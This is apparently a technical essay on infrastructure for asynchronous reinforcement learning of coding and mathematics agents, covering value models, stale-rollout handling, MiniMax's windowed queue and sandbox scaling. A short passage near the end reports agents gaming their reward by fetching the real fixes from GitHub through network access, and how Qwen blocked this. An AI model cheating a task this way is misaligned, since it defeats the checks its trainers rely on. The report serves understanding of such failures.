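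SAO updates the value model twice for every policy update, because a value model that falls behind the policy makes wrong predictions, and the advantages become noisy. With only one update, the score fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems.

The value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mostly because of its attention layers, so SAO freezes those layers and trains the expert layers. Training all the layers lowered the AIME 2025 score to 90.6% but left BeyondAIME almost unchanged, at 74.5%, so the benefit of freezing is less certain than it would seem from AIME 2025 alone.

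Hou and colleagues also pretrain the value model on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning begins, and call this essential. They haven't released the pretrained model or described how they built its training data. The value model also adds to the memory needed for training, since it is roughly a second copy of the policy and takes up a similar amount of memory.

### What SAO gained, and how much came from clipping

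The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. For mathematics, Hou and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning with a Python tool. Each update used 128 rollouts, either one for each of 128 problems or, for GRPO, eight for each of 16 problems. The coding agents could take up to 300 turns.

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while SAO trained stably for about 1,000. All scores below are percentages.

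| Benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO with double-sided clipping | SAO | Clipping's part of SAO's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 | 9.3 of 13.1 points |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 16.0 of 20.0 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 | 8.0 of 12.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 14.2 of 18.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | Not reported | 27.0 | 29.8 | Unknown |

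On the four mathematics benchmarks, between 65% and 80% of SAO's lead over GRPO came from clipping, which works just as well with groups of rollouts. The GRPO scores are the last ones before its training collapsed, so part of clipping's contribution was that it let training continue. Single rollouts and the value model added about 4 points on each benchmark. On AIME 2025, that is roughly one problem out of 30, averaged over 16 runs. The two methods performed similarly for the first 400 steps, and then SAO pulled ahead.

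On the coding benchmark, GRPO with clipping added 4.0 points to the original model's score, and SAO added another 2.8, or 14 of the 500 problems. Without a score for plain GRPO, we can't tell how much of the 4.0 points came from clipping rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Besides adding a limit, double-sided clipping changed the denominator of the ratio. The plain GRPO baseline took it from the latest old policy, which may not be the version that generated the token, while the clipped version used the recorded probabilities. So the collapse may have come from the missing limit, wrong ratios, or both. I suspect the ratios, because Bai and colleagues' GRPO runs used recorded probabilities with ordinary clipping, allowed a staleness of up to 16, and lasted all 500 steps without collapsing. However, their model had only 4 billion parameters and no expert layers, and expert layers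 can make training less stable.

Hou and colleagues didn't compare SAO with AReaL's two-policy method or report GLM-5.2's scores both with and without SAO. Zhipu's use of SAO to train a 750-billion-parameter model is good evidence that it can work at that scale, but all the measured gains come from a model 25 times smaller.

### SAO without the pretrained value model

Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested whether SAO works without Zhipu's value model. Their version, LiSAO, uses a value model that starts as a copy of the policy and has had no pretraining. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on mathematics, with and without a Python tool.

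The value model started untrained, and when policy updates began at step 10, its predictions had larger errors than always guessing the average would have had. It matched that guess at about step 30 without tools and step 36 with them. At step 100, LiSAO was 9.9 points behind GRPO on mathematics without tools and 6.0 points behind with them. By step 500, it was only 1.7 points behind without tools and was 1.4 points ahead with them.

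Bai and colleagues' explanation for the difference seems plausible. A mathematics solution written in one go gets a single reward at the end and has few distinct steps to blame for a wrong answer, so a group average does nearly as well as a value model. A rollout with tools contains separate decisions that a value model can learn to tell apart.

Their improved method, Li²SAO, uses groups while the value model is learning:

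1. It starts with eight rollouts per problem and trains the policy with GRPO's advantages.
2. It trains the value model to predict each rollout's reward minus the group average. This forces the value model to learn why one attempt beat another, since it can't lower its error just by recognizing easy problems.
3. It ignores the opening tokens that successful and failed attempts have in common, and adds a penalty when the value model ranks a failure above a success.
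4. It switches permanently to single rollouts once the value model ranks more than 65% of such pairs correctly and explains more than 20% of the variation in rewards, for 10 steps in a row. If this hasn't happened by step 150, it switches anyway.

The switch happened at step 142 without tools and step 137 with them, so the value model barely passed the test in time. The first two score columns below show average percentages across three years of AIME, and the other two show SWE-bench Verified scores for 30-billion-parameter models after 200 steps.

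| Method | Mathematics, no tool | Mathematics with Python | SWE-bench, general model | SWE-bench, coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| GSPO | Not tested | Not tested | 25.8 | 53.6 |
| LiSAO | 61.9 | 63.2 | 25.4 | 53.2 |
| Li²SAO | 67.0 | 64.6 | 27.2 | 54.2 |

Li²SAO came first in every column, but its margins on coding were small. On the coding model, it led GSPO by 0.6 points, or three problems. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one ratio for a whole response, still uses groups, and it beat LiSAO on both coding models.

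Single rollouts saved time more reliably. Li²SAO took 28.9 hours without tools and 33.1 hours with them, 21% and 16% less than GRPO took with its better division of GPUs, even though Li²SAO also had to train a value model. Bai and colleagues tried only one division of GPUs for Li²SAO, so another might save more time.

### FlashREINFORCE and the ways training fails

Hu and colleagues remove the value model. FlashREINFORCE runs one rollout per task and compares each reward with the average of the whole batch, usually 128 tasks. This comparison is crude because a failure on a nearly impossible task counts as much as a failure on an easy one. Hu and colleagues rely on the larger variety of tasks to compensate.

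For stale data, FlashREINFORCE weights tokens by their importance ratios but drops whole rollouts instead of single tokens. If a token's probability was $p$ when the model wrote it and is $q$ now, its drift is

$$d = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The trainer averages this drift over the rollout and drops the rollout if the average exceeds a threshold, with 0.05 as the suggested default. The three tokens in the clipping example have drifts of 0.026, 0.087 and 0.052. Their average is 0.055, so the trainer would drop a rollout of only these three tokens. The third token has by far the most extreme ratio but not the largest drift, because it was unlikely under both the old and new policies.

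Real rollouts contain many tokens that have barely changed. In one long run the average drift was below 0.001, and in another test a threshold of 0.003 removed only 0.13% of rollouts. So the rule discards very little data, but each rejection throws away an entire rollout, which wastes a lot of sandbox time when the task is long.

Finally, FlashREINFORCE gives every rollout the same total weight. Many trainers average over tokens instead, so longer rollouts count for more. For example, a successful rollout might have 2,000 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a failed one 8,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. Averaging over tokens gives them weights of +0.1 and −0.4, so the update mostly discourages what the model did, whereas the two balance if each rollout counts equally.

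Hu and colleagues changed these choices one at a time and recorded what went wrong. The first row compares the full method with GRPO.

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO instead of FlashREINFORCE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Stopped calling the Python tool within about 200 steps |
| Learning only from successes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool calls; average accuracy of 9.8%, compared with 36.2% |
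| Averaging over tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Within 150 updates, responses grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens and 45.3% hit the length limit |
| Dropping tokens instead of rollouts | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Training reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01 by update 1,237 |
| No dropping at all | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy levelled off at 30.6%, compared with 33.7% |

The loss of tool use is the most worrying of these for anyone training agents. At step 600, the GRPO model made no tool calls and averaged 30.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, while the FlashREINFORCE model made 3.25 calls per rollout and averaged 37.0%. Once a model stops calling tools, its rollouts contain no useful calls to reinforce, so it is unlikely to recover by itself. The problem may also not show up in the reward. The GRPO model did better on one of the three benchmarks, 32.3% to 28.8%, so a lab that watched only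 that score would have missed the failure. Hu and colleagues don't establish why the GRPO model stopped calling tools, and stale data may not have been the cause.

The collapse from dropping single tokens may not carry over to SAO, because the test used a far stricter rule. Its threshold of 0.001 removes a token whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, a ratio of 1.06, whereas SAO keeps ratios up to 6.0. But SAO's runs ended at about the point where the test run failed, so they don't rule out a later collapse. Hu and colleagues' argument also applies to SAO in principle, since dropping a token doesn't change the text that later tokens depend on. Someone would have to run SAO for several thousand steps to find out whether this matters in practice.

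FlashREINFORCE ran for 6,000 updates at a staleness of about 4 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and for 1,450 updates at a staleness of about 8 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Hu and colleagues also compared single rollouts with groups by training on 32 problems with four attempts each, keeping everything else in FlashREINFORCE the same. Over nearly 4,000 updates, single rollouts were ahead by an average of 0.43 points, less than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next. Training with groups was also stable. Together with SAO's results, this suggests that training stays stable mainly because stale data is controlled, and that the main benefit of single rollouts is not having to wait for a group to finish.

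It is less clear whether agents need a value model. When Hou and colleagues replaced their value model with the average of the last eight rewards for each problem, the score on AIME 2025 was 79.8%, slightly below the model's score before reinforcement learning. FlashREINFORCE did well with an even simpler average, taken over a whole batch, but it also used a different rule for stale data. Nobody has compared it directly with SAO. FlashREINFORCE's tool-use runs allowed at most 10 turns, compared with 300 for SAO's coding agents, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a value model may be better at assigning credit across many turns.

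## How MiniMax's Forge keeps short tasks from crowding out long ones

SAO's trainer can use a rollout as soon as it has a reward, so rollouts from the quickest tasks reach the trainer first. MiniMax tried to limit this effect in Forge, the system it used to train its M2.5 model, by restricting which finished rollouts the trainer may take.

### When the fastest rollouts go first

Suppose a system launches 100 tasks at once, half of which take 10 minutes and half 60, and trains on rollouts in batches of 50 as they finish. The short tasks all finish at minute 10 and fill the first batch. If the system launches nothing else, the second batch arrives at minute 60 and contains only long tasks.

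A real system would refill its slots. If each free slot is equally likely to draw a short or a long task, about 97 short tasks and no long ones will have finished by minute 50. The original 50 long tasks all finish at minute 60. If finished tasks are grouped into batches of 50 in the order they finish, the first batch is all short tasks, the second nearly all short, and the third nearly all long.

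If the system discards nothing, the mix of finished rollouts evens out over time, because both kinds of task start equally often and every rollout eventually reaches the trainer. Long tasks stay in their slots six times as long, so they come to occupy about 86 of the 100 slots. Short tasks keep a lead of about 70 finished rollouts, which makes them 50.4% of the total after 10,000 rollouts.

The immediate harm comes from swings between batches. If one update uses only short tasks and the next uses only long ones, the second may partly reverse the first. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), the February post that introduced the system, attributes oscillating gradients and unstable training to such swings, but shows no run in which this happened. Qin and colleagues' test of partial rollouts is some evidence of harm, with the caveats given earlier.

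The swings shrink as the slots' start times spread out, but can return whenever a system launches a large batch at once. Setting a ratio for each type of task, as GLM-5's orchestrator does, wouldn't fully solve this, because coding tasks alone can take from minutes to hours.

MiniMax describes the early batches as "easy", but a task's running time doesn't always match its difficulty. For example, a one-line bug fix can take an hour if its test suite takes that long to run.

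### The windowed queue

Forge keeps tasks in a queue in the order it launched them. Strict first in, first out (FIFO) would make the trainer use them in exactly that order, so one slow task would hold up everything behind it. MiniMax's "windowed FIFO" relaxes this. If the oldest task the trainer hasn't used is at position $i$, the trainer can take finished rollouts only from positions

$$i,\ i+1,\ \ldots,\ i+W-1$$

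where $W$ is the size of the window. Inside the window it can take them in any order. A finished rollout beyond the window has to wait, and the window moves forward only when the trainer has used the oldest task. MiniMax's example sets $W$ to 30% of the number of tasks in the queue.

Suppose the 100 tasks from the example alternate between short and long, and the window is 30. At minute 10, the trainer can take the 15 short tasks in the window, which covers positions 1 to 30. Taking task 1 moves the window to positions 2 to 31, which adds one more short task. Task 2 is long, so the window stays there until minute 60, while 34 finished short tasks wait outside it. The table compares other window sizes, assuming the trainer takes whatever is available in queue order.

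| Window | Rollouts available at minute 10 | First batch of 50 ready | Short tasks in it | Long tasks in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict order) | 1 | Minute 60 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 16 | Minute 60 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 41 | Minute 60 | 41 | 9 |
| 100 (no restriction) | 50 | Minute 10 | 50 | 0 |

With batches of 50, the window of 30 keeps the mix balanced but saves no time over strict order. The window of 80 is the worst choice here, since the trainer waits the full hour and still gets a lopsided batch. Smaller batches make the window more useful. If each update needed only 10 rollouts, the trainer could make one update at minute 10 with a window of 30, none under strict order, and five with no restriction. The right window depends on the batch size, but MiniMax gives neither the batch size nor the length of its queue.

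The window also changes which rollouts become stale. Suppose the trainer uses batches of 10 and the model generated all 100 rollouts with its starting weights. Without the window, the short tasks go into the first five updates and have an average staleness of 2, while the long tasks go into the last five and average 7. With a window of 30, the averages are 4.3 and 4.7. Total staleness is the same, but the long tasks' share of it falls from 78% to about 53%. A system that drops stale rollouts, as GLM-5's does, should therefore discard fewer long tasks.

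A window can only make up for a limited delay. If task 1 took ten hours, the trainer could use tasks 2 to 30 but would then have to wait.

MiniMax's May 2026 technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, says that a 30% window kept the data close to strict order while "substantially reducing cluster idle time". The report gives no figures for idle time and doesn't compare training stability across window sizes. Under the rules, a window clearly limits the swings between batches, but it is still unknown whether the swings do enough damage to justify the waiting.

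### What Forge does with stale tokens

Forge still trains on stale rollouts, so it also needs a rule for extreme importance ratios. It uses CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization), an algorithm from an earlier MiniMax model. CISPO caps the ratio instead of dropping the token, so a token with importance ratio $r_t$ and advantage $A_t$ contributes

$$\min(r_t,\ 1+\epsilon)\, A_t$$

where $1+\epsilon$ is the cap. Take the three tokens from the SAO example, with ratios of 1.5, 0.6 and 8.0 and an advantage of −0.25. If the cap is 4, they contribute −0.375, −0.15 and −1.0. SAO's mathematics settings would drop the last two tokens completely.

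Every token therefore contributes to the CISPO update, including rare ones whose probability has changed a lot. But very stale tokens also keep some influence, and the third token here still counts for more than the other two combined.

### Training agents that Forge can't see inside

The program around a model, often called a scaffold, decides what text the model sees and runs its tool calls. MiniMax found that the same model could perform very differently in different scaffolds, so it wanted to train across many of them. Some are proprietary, and the trainer can't inspect their inner workings.

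Such an agent only has to send its model requests to Forge's gateway, as it would to any other model service. The gateway passes each request to the generation servers, and a data pool collects the model's input, the model's response, and what the environment returned. Forge doesn't observe how the agent manages its memory or divides work among sub-agents.

It can train without this information because each request and its response form a separate training sample. If an agent replaces its first 30 turns with a summary, the next request contains that summary, and the trainer uses exactly the text the model received, regardless of who wrote the summary or why. Rewards can still depend on the whole rollout. *SeamlessFlow* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) had already described a system that separates the trainer from the agent's own program, and slime's coding example does something similar with Claude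 Code.

When MiniMax controls the scaffold, it trims and summarizes old text during training, so the model can learn to keep the information it will need later. A model trained only on complete histories would first encounter shortened ones after deployment.

### Computing shared text once

Treating every request as a separate sample repeats a lot of text. The 40-turn rollout in the GLM-5 router example ends with 20,000 tokens, but splitting it into 40 samples would produce 410,000.

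Forge uses prefix tree merging to avoid processing the same opening text more than once. It arranges samples that begin with the same text into a tree, with the shared text as the trunk and the different continuations as branches. Each branch can draw on the trunk but not on the other branches. This gives the same result as processing the samples separately, because a token's computation depends only on the text before it. Forge then splits the tree back into samples and calculates each one's loss as usual.

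MiniMax reports that this method sped up training 40-fold, which the later technical report changes to "up to" 40-fold. The M2.5 model card gives roughly the same figure after describing both the merging and the asynchronous scheduling, so it is less clear there which one produced the speed-up.

A saving of this size is possible, but it depends on the comparison. For $T$ turns of equal length, merging reduces the number of tokens to process by a factor of

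$$\frac{1+2+\cdots+T}{T} = \frac{T+1}{2}$$

so a 40-fold reduction needs 79 turns. The baseline also has to process every turn separately. A trainer that already treats an uninterrupted conversation as one long sequence, as slime does, avoids most of this repetition without a tree. It would gain mainly when several rollouts share text, and that may save little. If eight rollouts of 20,000 tokens share a 2,000-token prompt, merging reduces the total by only 9%.

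The benefit also shrinks when an agent rewrites its history. If it deletes a tool result near the start of the conversation, everything after that point has a different prefix, so the trainer has to process it again.

Even if training really became 40 times as fast, a synchronous loop that divides its time as Zhu and colleagues measured would run only about 1.2 times as fast. In an asynchronous system like Forge, the main benefit would be that training needs fewer GPUs, leaving more for generation.

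### Making long rollouts faster

For generation, Forge separates prefill from decode and uses multi-token prediction, as GLM-5 does. It keeps training the prediction layers alongside the policy, because drafts from fixed layers would match the policy's output less and less as the policy changed. Forge stores KV caches in a shared pool in a distributed file system. Its router chooses a server by comparing the wait for a busy one with the overhead of moving the cache to a free one, whereas GLM-5's router is designed to keep each rollout in one place.

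MiniMax also rewards the model for finishing sooner. One part of the reward depends on

$$\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}$$

which is the rollout's clock time divided by a reference time, and the reward falls as this ratio rises. An agent that runs three independent 10-minute tests at once finishes 20 minutes earlier than one that runs them in sequence, so it scores higher. Kimi's critical-step limit has a similar purpose but counts steps instead of minutes. Clock time captures slow tools better, but it also rewards an agent for skipping a slow test. The reward for solving the task has to be strong enough to outweigh that.

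### From M2.5 to M4

While training M2.5, MiniMax worked with more than 100,000 different scaffolds and environments and processed millions of samples a day, with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. If a sample is one request and response, and each rollout takes 40 requests, a million samples would be only 25,000 rollouts. The 100,000 figure counts distinct scaffolds and environments, so it isn't comparable with Kimi K2.5's 100,000 simultaneous agent tasks.

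MiniMax also deliberately moved the M2 models from short tasks to long ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes raising the maximum context length and task difficulty in stages, while mixing reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks within each stage. MiniMax chooses when these shifts happen, unlike the swings that the window is meant to prevent.

The lab's newest model, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion for each token. As of 4 December, MiniMax had promised to release the model's weights but hadn't yet done so, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes the system used to train M4, which handles contexts of a million tokens on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips.

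MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning. It kept CISPO but trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. For M2.5, it had argued for training on all domains together. Tasks in a single-domain queue may be more similar in length, which would reduce the need for the window.

MiniMax may also have changed the window when it reworked its scheduling for M4. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said on 6 December that the company had rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026). M4's training also used on the order of a million sandboxes, with protection against individual failures during very long tasks. A windowed queue would need such protection because one failed sandbox at the front could eventually stop the trainer.

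## What Qwen3-Coder's 20,000 parallel environments involve

Every system described so far depends on running many sandboxes at once. In July 2025, Alibaba's model team, Qwen, called this the key challenge in training Qwen3-Coder, its 480-billion-parameter coding model, on long tasks. The team had built a system on Alibaba Cloud "capable of running 20,000 independent environments in parallel".

Qwen's announcement gives 20,000 as the number of environments its system could run in parallel. The announcement doesn't specify the average number in use, the length of a rollout, the number of chips generating text, or whether training was asynchronous. The system also ran evaluations, so training may never have used all 20,000 environments at once.

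The number of GPUs matters because sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model's output. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon uses to train coding agents. In a sample of that service's rollouts, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model. At those rates, between 14,800 and 18,200 of Qwen's 20,000 sandboxes would be waiting at any moment. Assuming one GPU can generate output for 64 rollouts at once, serving them all would take about 230 to 285 GPUs. With half as many GPUs, rollouts would queue for the model and take nearly twice as long, so 10,000 sandboxes would produce almost as much training data as 20,000.

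### Why sandboxes become a limit of their own

Sandboxes run on CPUs, usually in different machines from the GPUs, so buying more GPUs doesn't provide more sandboxes. *MegaFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the security rules of typical training clusters forbid running arbitrary containers. Alibaba therefore moved its environments to rented cloud machines.

The constraint is usually a service that all the sandboxes share, and rarely money. Yan and colleagues estimate that Amazon's sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as its GPUs. Amazon's team first used one of the company's own cloud products, which by default allowed 1,000 sandboxes at once and 30 stop requests per second. When many short rollouts ended together, stop requests reached about 117 per second, and rollouts timed out.

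The team then moved to its own cluster, where each sandbox needs a network address and each machine prepares only a limited number in advance. In one test, the cluster's default scheduler put up to 65 of 1,000 new sandboxes on the same machine, and 254 of the 1,000 failed to get an address at the first attempt. When the team put at most three sandboxes on each machine, none failed.

Infrastructure failures can stop a large share of rollouts. In one of Amazon's four production campaigns, only 69.5% of attempts to start a rollout obtained a sandbox. Twelve of the campaign's 39 runs hit failures in the cluster's shared services, and each retry counted as another attempt. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts succeeded. A trainer needs a way to tell these failures from the model's own, such as GLM-5's filter for crashed sandboxes.

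Sandboxes delay training very little when nothing fails. Yan and colleagues traced what the trainer was waiting for in 3,734 steps. Waiting for a rollout's sandbox took at most 0.9% of the time, and waiting for a fresh sandbox to run the final tests took 4.5% to 6.8%. But most of these runs used only 16 GPUs, so the shares could be higher in a run that needs thousands of sandboxes at once.

### From image download to deletion

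A sandbox starts from an image, a package that contains an operating system, the project and the software the project needs. The table shows a coding task running in a sandbox with two virtual processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, Amazon's usual size.

| Step | Processor | Memory | Storage | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download the image | Unpacks the files | Little | Often several gigabytes | The compressed image |
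| Start | A short burst | Reserves 8 GB | An empty layer for changes | One address |
| Run commands | Two cores reserved but mostly idle | Stays reserved | Files the agent writes | Commands, their output and any permitted downloads |
| Run the tests | Another burst, in a second sandbox | Another 8 GB | A clean copy of the project | A second address |
| Delete | Almost none | Released | Changes erased; the image may stay for reuse | Addresses released |

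Downloading the image often takes longer than the rest of start-up. For images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, Amazon's median creation time was 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates one-time startup delays from delays that recur with every action. A 17.4-second startup takes up 2.4% of the time for an environment that runs for 12 minutes, but only 0.2% for one that runs for two hours. The total time spent sending commands grows with the number of turns. A command that did nothing took 2 milliseconds in Sandman and 204 milliseconds in OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative. Over 100 turns, this adds up to 0.2 seconds in Sandman and about 20 seconds in OpenSandbox.

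The sandbox does little while the model is writing. A sample of 198 Amazon sandboxes used, on average, 10.5% of their reserved processor capacity and 1.9% of their reserved memory. Other sandboxes can't use the rest because Amazon keeps it reserved.

The tests run in a second sandbox that the agent hasn't touched, and that sandbox's settings can change the reward. Yan and colleagues ran the known correct fixes for 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, and 15 got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outside network access. A model that wrote one of those 15 fixes could get a reward of zero. Before training, Amazon now confirms that each task's known fix passes and an empty one fails.

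If the trainer cancels a slow request for a sandbox, the cluster may still create the sandbox, with no program left to use or delete it. In one stress test, 5,904 of these abandoned sandboxes remained until the whole job shut down. Sandman now tracks every request it sends, even after the trainer has cancelled it.

Keeping sandboxes ready in advance avoids most of the wait, but an idle sandbox still reserves its processors and memory. In three pairs of Amazon training runs, a pool of prepared test sandboxes cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but multiplied total reserved processor time by 2.46. Training steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer, so the runs don't show a reliable speed-up.

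### How many starts 20,000 sandboxes need

If the number of running sandboxes stays constant, the system has to start one whenever another ends:

$$\text{starts per minute} = \frac{\text{sandboxes running}}{\text{average lifetime in minutes}}$$

The table applies this to 20,000 sandboxes that are always in use. It also assumes that every start downloads a 4-gigabyte image, which is the worst case because machines usually have some images already.

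| Average lifetime | Starts per minute | Starts per second | Image downloads | Rollouts finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1,667 | 27.8 | 111 GB per second | 100,000 |
| Two hours | 167 | 2.8 | 11 GB per second | 10,000 |

Using a separate sandbox for each test run would roughly double the number of starts. Qwen's 20,000 parallel environments would need very different systems depending on how long each rollout lasts. Short tasks put most of the load on start-up and downloads, while long tasks shift it to memory, because each finished rollout has occupied its sandbox for ten times as long.

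In Amazon's largest comparison, Sandman delivered 10,000 sandboxes in 308 seconds, or about 32 per second. The 12-minute workload would continuously need 86% of that rate, and would exceed it if tests ran in separate sandboxes. The two-hour workload would need 9%.

These averages assume that starts are spread evenly. A synchronous trainer may request all its sandboxes at once, and even Amazon's asynchronous runs started unevenly. One campaign averaged 1.8 requests per second but reached 132 in a single second when two runs began together. In another test, Sandman received two bursts of 10,000 requests 15 seconds apart and took 951 seconds, almost 16 minutes, to deliver all 20,000 sandboxes. The sandboxes were small and their images were already on the machines, but the cluster had room for only about 11,600 at a time, so some requests waited for earlier sandboxes to end. With a delay like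 that and 12-minute rollouts, the first sandboxes would finish before the last ones started.

### How MegaFlow schedules tasks

Qwen's later coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's MegaFlow system ran its coding tasks on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Each task has three stages:

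1. **Rollout.** The agent program and the environment usually run in neighbouring containers on the same machine, so commands don't have far to travel.
2. **Evaluation.** A separate container runs the checks.
3. **Post-processing.** Another program reads the results and extracts the scores.

MegaFlow starts tasks in the order they arrive, which Zhang and colleagues found sufficient. This order determines only when a task starts, unlike the queue in MiniMax's Forge, which restricts when the trainer can use its result.

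The scheduler assigns machines in two modes. In ephemeral mode, it rents a new machine for each task and gives it up afterwards, so tasks can't interfere with each other. In persistent mode, it keeps a pool of machines and separates successive tasks with containers. The system prevents overload by limiting how fast tasks can call the model, how many tasks run at once, and each user's share of the machines.

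Zhang and colleagues compared ephemeral mode with packing up to 50 tasks onto each of a few large machines. The figures come from more than 130,000 production tasks.

| | MegaFlow, ephemeral mode | Large shared machines |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 8 cores, 16 GB of memory | 208 cores, 3 TB of memory |
| Most tasks at once | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Time to finish | About 100 minutes | 100 to 110 minutes |
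| Start-up, from one task to many | 1 to 6 minutes | 1 to 13 minutes |
| Cost of 2,000 tasks | $1,005 | $1,470 |

MegaFlow cost about 50 cents per task instead of 74, a saving of 32%. Some of that saving probably comes from the type of large machine it was compared with. Each large machine ran 50 tasks and had about 60 gigabytes of memory per task, while tasks on the small machines used around 2. The 50 tasks also shared a network connection only ten times as fast as one small machine's. A large machine with less memory and a faster connection might have narrowed the cost gap.

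Persistent mode avoided most of the start-up delay. Environments were ready in under a minute regardless of how many tasks were running, and a whole task took about 75 minutes, compared with 90 in ephemeral mode. More than 2 million production tasks ran in persistent mode.

Zhang and colleagues say that MegaFlow has handled tens of thousands of tasks at once, but their detailed measurements stop at 10,000, half of Qwen's figure. They don't say whether MegaFlow is the system in Qwen's announcement. The version that ran Qwen3-Coder-Next's tasks used Kubernetes, which they described in January as not optimized for training agents, so that version may perform differently from the one they measured.

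### What the environments were for

A single training run can use far fewer than 20,000 environments. In the reinforcement learning run that Zhang and colleagues describe, each step used 1,024 environments, for 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each. A system with 20,000 environments could serve 19 such runs at once, or one run alongside evaluation and data production. At 50 cents per rollout, the cloud machines for one step would cost about $512.

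Each rollout could take up to 100 turns, with a penalty of 0.5 if the agent hadn't finished by then. The team trained models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters and reported steady improvement over 100 training steps. They didn't say whether the next step's rollouts started before the current update had finished.

The training tasks came from public collections and Alibaba's own synthetic data. The team began with 58,771 environments and removed those where the model always passed or always failed, which left 23,550. A 100-step run makes 6,400 draws from this pool, so it uses at most 27% of the environments. A machine that downloads a task's image may therefore not use it again after that task's 16 rollouts.

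Qwen3-Coder-Next had a much larger supply of tasks. According to its report, one method produced roughly 800,000 by adding bugs to projects that already had working containers and tests. The pipeline keeps a bug only if it makes an existing test fail and undoing the change makes the test pass again. It then writes a description of the problem for the agent and leaves out the test files that would reveal the bug. Many of these tasks can presumably share an image because they start from the same projects.

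A second method starts from real GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. An agent builds a container and a script that distinguishes the faulty code from the fixed version. Qwen used its synthetic tasks both for reinforcement learning and to generate example rollouts for an earlier stage of training, so reinforcement learning probably didn't cover all 800,000 tasks.

At 100 minutes per task, 20,000 parallel environments would take about 2.8 days to run every task once and 44 days to run every task 16 times. Running every task once would cost about $400,000 at MegaFlow's measured price.

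The average rollout of Qwen3-Coder-Next's software-engineering expert grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, even though Qwen penalized rollouts that exceeded a maximum number of turns. If each turn takes the same time, the same number of sandboxes will finish 62% fewer rollouts per hour by the end of training.

Agents also learned to use their network access to reconnect their copy of a project to GitHub and download the real fix. Qwen responded by blocking any command that contained both a repository link and a download tool such as `git` or `curl`. It couldn't cut off the network completely because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. After manual checks, Qwen reported that the cheating had effectively stopped.

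The technical report doesn't repeat the 20,000 figure or specify whether this training was asynchronous. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5, a later general model with 397 billion parameters, mentions "asynchronous RL frameworks" and reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments", but neither phrase shows how Qwen trained the original Qwen3-Coder. The second phrase could mean a million environments over the whole of training or a million at once.

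### DeepSeek fits more sandboxes on each machine

DeepSeek, another open-weight lab, describes a sandbox platform called DSec in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It offers four kinds of sandbox: ready-made containers for short function calls, ordinary containers, microVMs, and full virtual machines for tasks that need a complete operating system such as Android.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of the platform has nearly 160 machines. It handles about 3 million sandboxes a day, with a peak of around 380,000 at once and more than 5,000 starts per second. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes. If every sandbox lasted that long, about 36,000 would be running on average, about a tenth of the peak. Some last more than three hours, so the true average is probably higher, but the gap shows that a peak figure is a poor guide to normal use.

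DeepSeek reaches this density by allocating sandboxes more processor time and memory in total than its machines have. About 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, so they are rarely busy at the same time. The table shows what 20,000 sandboxes would need under each design. The DSec figures are based on the hardware of one unit divided by that unit's peak number of sandboxes.

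| System | Cores per sandbox | Memory per sandbox | Hardware for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaFlow | 8 | 16 GB | 160,000 cores, 320 TB |
| Sandman, usual coding size | 2 | 8 GB | 40,000 cores, 160 TB |
| DSec at its peak | 0.08 | 0.66 GB | 1,600 cores, 13 TB |

The hundredfold difference between DSec and MegaFlow is only a rough guide, because the two systems run different mixes of tasks and don't define "core" in exactly the same way. In DeepSeek's tests, sharing processor cores with other work raised delays for time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%. Special scheduling reduced that increase to 17.3%. Delays like this could make correct code fail a test that has a time limit.

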